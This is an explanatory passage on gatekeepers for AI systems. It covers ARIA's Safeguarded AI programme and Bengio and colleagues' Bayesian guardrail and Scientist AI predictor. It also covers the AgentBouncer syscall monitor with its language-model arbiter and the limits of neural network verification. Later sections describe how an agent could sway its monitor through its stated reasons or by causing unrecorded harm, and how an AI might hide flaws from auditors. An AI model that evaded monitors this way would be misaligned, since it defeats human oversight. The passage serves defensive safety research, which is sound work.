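ARIA planned to give a single organisation £18 million to develop the gatekeeper's AI components, but cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. He wanted to extend the programme's mathematical tools beyond control systems to software and hardware, and suggested a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a first demonstration.

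ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page records further changes to the programme. ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show companies a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat service. ARIA said rapid progress had since disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann became programme director and Dalrymple a technical adviser. Kathleen Fisher, who had led the HACMS programme, is now ARIA's chief executive.

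In May 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, offered £20 million to teams that would use AI to build verified software. ARIA later chose eight projects to share £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and on code in Android devices. The call warned that the specification may be incomplete and that the trusted computing base may contain assumptions that fail in use. ARIA therefore planned for an independent red team to attack each system for one week in every eight-week cycle.

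Software is easier to prove things about than a power grid because its behaviour depends mostly on things people designed. But the call left out attacks that use deception, bad configuration, compromised suppliers or physical side channels. ARIA estimated that attacks which don't rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost comes from attacks that these proofs would not cover.

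Ammann set out the programme's new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* the same month. The programme moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity and returning to energy, transport and other physical systems as the tools improve. Its goals still include designs that combine a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup.

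Ammann wrote that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the trust base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". In a benchmark cited in the cybersecurity call, AI models received more than 12,000 formal specifications in three programming languages and produced verified programs for between 27 and 82 percent of them, depending on the language. The benchmark didn't test whether AI can work out what people want a program to do, because the models started from finished specifications.

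The thesis proposes tools that would show auditors unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team could supervise many AI agents. AI systems would probably find many of these cases too, and a system that wanted to protect a flaw in the model could leave out the cases that reveal it. Ammann's open questions for the programme included how far its benefits depend on AI systems being aligned and reliable.

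## Gatekeepers that contain a learned model

Some gatekeepers use a neural network to help decide which actions go ahead, usually because nobody can write a formula for what they have to judge. The scales in the 2024 framework allow learned parts. But a network that helps make this decision is part of the trusted base, unlike a network that searches for proofs, which can be wrong without doing harm because a checker tests its work.

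Researchers have published two quite different designs of this kind. One is a guardrail that weighs many theories of the world and blocks an action if a plausible theory predicts too much harm. The other is AgentBouncer, in which fixed rules decide most of an agent's requests and a language model decides the rest.

### A guardrail with many theories of the world

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers what a gatekeeper can do when nobody knows which world model is right. Its proposed guardrail keeps a set of theories, each of which predicts future observations and how likely an action is to cause harm. Each theory is weighted by its posterior probability, which is proportional to its initial weight (its prior) times the probability it gave to the data so far, so theories that predict well gain weight.

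Bengio and colleagues compared the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates can understate the risk if the person who is right is in a minority. Using the most pessimistic estimate avoids this, but a large committee may well include somebody who expects disaster from everything. The guardrail therefore considers only theories that are still plausible. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps one if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. It refuses an action if the chance of harm under any of the kept theories is above a threshold C.

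Take the car that wants to accelerate 40 metres from an obstacle, and suppose the guardrail has three theories about the road.

| Theory | Weight | Chance of a collision | Weight needed if α = 0.05 | Weight needed if α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| Damp | 0.08 | 2% | 0.049 | 0.0098 |
| Wet | 0.02 | 99% | 0.050 | 0.010 |

If C is 5 percent and α is 0.05, the guardrail drops the wet-road theory and lets the car accelerate, because the highest remaining estimate is 2 percent. If α is 0.01 instead, the guardrail keeps the wet-road theory and refuses to let the car accelerate. A guardrail that used the weighted average of the three estimates, about 2.2 percent, would let the car accelerate.

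### The bound and what it assumes

Let P be the prior of the true theory and δ the chance of failure that the designer will accept. Bengio and colleagues proved that if α < δP, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm according to any theory the guardrail keeps

The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the current weight of the true theory. Because the true theory generates the data, W doesn't rise on average from one step to the next. By Jean Ville's 1939 inequality, the probability that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δP, which is more than α. The weights add up to 1, so any theory with a weight above α stays in the set. The highest estimate in the set is therefore at least as high as the true theory's.

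This guarantee covers every step at once, so unlike (1 − ε)ⁿ it doesn't weaken as a run gets longer. But it applies only to the estimates, and the risk of harm can still grow with each action. If the guardrail allows actions that each have a 10 percent chance of causing harm, a run of 25 such actions causes harm with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 percent.

The most important assumption is that the set of theories includes the true one, with a prior above zero. A guardrail whose theories cover only dry and damp roads guarantees nothing on a wet road, however small α is. More data may not help. Bengio and colleagues gave an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin when one theory predicts 90 percent heads and the other predicts 10 percent. The theories' weights never settle, and each repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 1.

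When observations are independent, the weight moves to the theories in the set that best match the data. But a theory can match the data and still be wrong about harm. For example, gentle braking produces the same data on dry and wet roads.

The theorem also assumes exact weights. Bengio and colleagues expected that a neural network would have to estimate them in practice, and listed the effect of its errors as an open problem.

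### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested the guardrail on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. A hidden code of ten binary digits determined the average rewards of ten actions. The guardrail therefore had 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories, one for each code, with equal priors. A reward above a set limit made the bandit "explode", which counted as harm and ended the episode. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps. Because the highest rewards were the harmful ones, the agent was drawn to dangerous actions, as a company might be when profit conflicts with safety.

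Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail rarely refused an action when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it refused almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a guardrail that used the weighted average. A guardrail that had access to the true code had almost no explosions when C was small enough.

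The theorem guarantees little at the less cautious settings. A 95 percent guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above 1/1,024. A realistic set of theories would be far larger, so the prior of the true one would probably be far smaller and the guardrail would have to be even more cautious. Bengio and colleagues list overcautiousness first among the open problems.

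### Scientist AI as a guardrail

Bengio and his co-authors later presented the guardrail as one use of Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) added two precautions. The guardrail can refuse questions whose premise is almost impossible, because a probability conditioned on an impossible premise is undefined. When the stakes are high, another instance of the system can also serve as a guardrail on the first.

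*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network, the predictor, that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Developers must never reward the predictor for what happens after they release its predictions, because it might then learn to slant its answers to cause particular outcomes.

The guardrail compares the predicted log-odds of harm if it releases an answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. For example, a rise in the chance of harm from 1 to 2 percent raises the log-odds by about 0.7. The 2026 guardrail uses a probability averaged over theories rather than the one given by the most pessimistic plausible theory, and relies on a cautious threshold to allow for errors.

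The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose errors would let too much harm past the guardrail:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The theorem groups possible predictors into bands by how much they disagree with the posterior overall. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C_bad is a limit on how much training can multiply that share. If the share is at most one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

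The proof takes only a few lines. The result depends on whether both factors are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can directly compute either. They argued that R_shell is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot causes such harm only if its guardrail misjudges 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

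The theorem doesn't assume independence, and independence seems unlikely after training. A network that has learned to underrate one kind of risk would probably do so across many conversations, which would make C_bad large.

The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or queries designed to mislead. Because it measures harm by the posterior, it can't reveal a hazard that the data don't show. The 2024 assumption that the true theory is in the set has in effect become an assumption that the posterior reflects the relevant dangers.

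### AgentBouncer: fixed rules and a language model

In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) built a gatekeeper for agents that write and repair software. It intercepts system calls before the kernel carries them out, a design they linked to Anderson's reference monitor. A separate proxy handles web requests.

AgentBouncer reduces each call to an operation, the file or other resource it affects, and, for files, whether the call would read or write. Sixty preset rules allow requests that most tasks need, such as running standard system programs. If neither a rule nor an earlier decision covers a request, AgentBouncer sends it to a language model, called the arbiter. The arbiter also receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it.

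The arbiter judges whether the request is necessary and whether it is safe. Its instructions are to refuse unsafe requests even if they are necessary, and to demand more certainty about safety when the need is less clear. For example, changing the user's shell settings may be appropriate if the task is to make a program easier to run, but not if it is to update a README file. AgentBouncer reuses each decision for the rest of the run, and the arbiter can extend a permission from one file to a whole folder.

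An average task without interference produced 28,167 requests. The preset rules settled 96.7 percent of them and stored decisions settled 3.3 percent, which left about eight requests for the arbiter. Sending every request to the arbiter would have cost about $13 and taken more than 25 hours per task.

Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer and several other defences on 340 cases in which something pushed the agent towards a harmful action during a programming task, and on 85 tasks without such interference.

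| Defence | Harmful actions that succeeded | Tasks completed without interference | Harmless tool calls that the defence made fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | – |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules for tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Llama Guard 4: a classifier judges each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| Drift: a language model compares tool calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
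| AgentSentinel: a language model judges events after they occur | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer without the arbiter | 0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

AgentBouncer added 47 seconds (79 percent) to the time an ordinary task took and $0.0036 (38 percent) to its cost. The difference in completed tasks between AgentBouncer and no defence was about one task in 85, which means little. AgentBouncer refused at least one request during 3.4 percent of harmless tool calls, but most of these calls still worked. For example, a command that lists files can show user numbers instead of names if it isn't allowed to look up the names.

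Of the 340 harmful actions, 36 succeeded. Most of these didn't look clearly harmful in isolation, and two succeeded because a stored permission was too broad. When the researchers used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and arbiter, 7.7 percent of harmful actions succeeded and the agent completed 87 percent of the ordinary tasks. The results depend on the model, so a developer who changes it has to test again. Testing on a fixed set of cases also doesn't measure how well the arbiter would handle an agent that searched for the arbiter's mistakes.

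Without the arbiter, AgentBouncer refused everything that its rules didn't allow. This blocked every harmful action, but it also stopped the agent from saving its changes to the code. The arbiter therefore provides most of the system's usefulness, and the harmful actions that succeeded in the full version appear to have depended on its decisions.

### What people can prove about a neural network

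The fixed parts of both designs could meet Anderson's third requirement. The procedure for selecting plausible theories is short, and people can read 60 rules one by one. The networks are far larger. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or about 1.4 million for each line of C covered by the first seL4 proof. Parameters and lines of code aren't equivalent, since a short program can run a huge network, but an engineer can rarely explain what a single parameter is for, as they could with a line of C.

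Verification tools for neural networks prove only that the output meets a given condition for every input in a given range. Many tools calculate the range of each layer's output from the range of the previous layer's output. For example, suppose a tiny network adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1. Each term is between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation puts the sum between 0 and 2, but the sum never exceeds 1 because one of the terms is always zero.

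To prove that the sum stays below 1.5, a tool can split the range at x = 0 and calculate each half, which gives a maximum of 1 in each. But a network with n units of this kind may need up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 units. Tools try to avoid most of these splits by calculating tighter ranges.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported on seven tools and 25 sets of test problems, including these:

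| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadcopter | 275 | The controller keeps the aircraft stable within a given region |
| Predictor of power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | Under small changes in demand, the settings don't break the grid's limits by more than a tolerance |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 doesn't change how the network classifies an image |
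| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to one or more pixels don't change the classification |

Transformers are also the basis of language models. The two contributed vision transformers have only two or three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify. A basic method could already prove some cases at this size, and those cases were left out. Llama Guard 4 has more than 150,000 times as many parameters as these vision transformers.

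VGG16 is much larger than the transformers, but each proof about it covers only small changes to one image and does not apply to other images. Kaulen and colleagues described neural network verification as an open problem.

Verifying AgentBouncer's arbiter would require a formula for "this request is safe and necessary for this task". Designers use a language model because they can't write that formula, so more computing power alone wouldn't make the arbiter verifiable. Scientist AI's network has a mathematically defined target, the posterior, but calculating it exactly is usually intractable, which leaves verifiers with nothing to compare the network's answers with.

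The 2026 papers don't close this gap. Joos and Pradel claimed no formal guarantee, and the theorem about Scientist AI concerns the range of predictors that training might produce, not any particular trained network. Both designs meet the third requirement only on the narrow reading, which counts a few lines of code as small even if they call a huge network.

### When the agent supplies part of the evidence

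An agent may be able to change a gatekeeper's decision without changing any code. AgentBouncer runs outside the container that holds the agent's tools, so the tools can't alter it. But its arbiter reads the agent's reason for each action, and outsiders may have influenced both that reason and the task description. Harmful actions succeeded in 14.1 percent of cases with misleading text in the task description and 7.1 percent of cases without it. Most of the actions that succeeded, however, weren't clearly harmful.

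The Bayesian guardrail learns from records of harm, and an agent may be able to influence those records. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues compared a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the records show harm. Both fit the data equally well while the records are accurate. If an agent ever causes harm that the records miss, the data start to favour the theory about records, and the guardrail may come to permit harm that leaves no record. They proposed setting α low enough to keep both theories and counting interference with the records as harm, so that the guardrail can try to prevent the first instance of interference.

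It is debatable whether Anderson's tamperproofing requirement covers this kind of influence. The panel wanted to stop people from altering the mechanism, and any mechanism's decisions depend on its inputs. A program that requests a different file can get a different decision without tampering with anything. On this view, an arbiter that decides wrongly because of misleading text is incorrect but has not been tampered with.

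But the 1972 mechanism judged a program's request against a table of permissions that the program couldn't edit. If the program had been able to edit the table, the panel would surely have considered the mechanism compromised, even with its code intact. A language model doesn't reliably keep the policy separate from the request. It processes the policy, the request and the agent's reasons as one text, and any part of that text can affect how it applies the policy.

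Developers can test for this by keeping the action and the user's real task the same and changing only what the agent says about them. If the decision changes, the agent has in effect edited the table. Revealing the problem takes at least two runs, and no finite number of tests can rule it out. The test is also strict, because it flags even honest explanations that change the decision. These may help the arbiter recognise a legitimate request, which is why Joos and Pradel include the agent's reasons.

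Anderson's requirement therefore seems to cover influence through inputs when the agent's words change the standard that the gatekeeper applies. The objection about correctness would succeed if someone had proved that the arbiter decides correctly for every input, since misleading text would then be harmless. Nobody can prove this of a language model, so designers have to protect its inputs as well as its code.

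### Limiting the agent's influence

A designer can restrict the judge's inputs to fixed types, as in the proposal to pass only limited data types between agents. AgentBouncer's requests already have a fixed form, and it withholds tool output from the arbiter. The arbiter would be harder to influence if it didn't receive the agent's reasons either, but it would probably make more mistakes. In one test category, 5 of 20 harmful actions succeeded because the arbiter couldn't see what the agent was writing to a file. Joos and Pradel suggested showing the arbiter this content, but that would also give the agent more ways to influence the decision.

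Scientist AI would label outside text as a claim that somebody made, so "the valve is closed" becomes "the operator wrote that the valve is closed". The predictor then has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues expected this to give partial protection against misleading inputs and false records planted in the training data. They said it doesn't rule out attacks that systematically affect the training data or the program that applies the labels. Labelled text is still free text, so the protection depends on what the network has learned to do with the labels.

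A gatekeeper with independent evidence relies less on what the agent reports. AgentBouncer gets the requested operation from the kernel, so the agent can mislead the arbiter about why it wants to delete a file, but not about which file.

A second judge may add little protection if it has learned the same mistakes as the first from the same data. Two judges that each miss 10 percent of harmful actions would both miss only 1 percent if their errors were independent, but up to the full 10 percent if they make the same mistakes.

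The strongest protection is to let the learned network only add refusals to those of the fixed rules, so that an action takes effect only if both allow it. An agent that influences the network still can't get an action past the fixed rules, so the network is outside the trusted base for any guarantee that rests on those rules alone. An influenced network could still refuse every action, which would stop a programming task but might be dangerous in a moving car. The Bayesian guardrail suits this arrangement because it only blocks actions an agent proposes.

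AgentBouncer's arbiter grants permissions that the preset rules don't. If it could only refuse, the agent would be left with those rules, under which it completed 8 percent of its tasks. Broader rules would help, but Joos and Pradel pointed out that rules permissive enough for every task would also allow actions that are harmful in some of them. Somebody would therefore have to write or approve rules for each task.

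An easier partial measure is to add rules that forbid actions no task should need. The arbiter can't override these rules, because AgentBouncer applies them without consulting it. The default list contains no such rules because Joos and Pradel wanted to avoid tailoring it to their own test cases.
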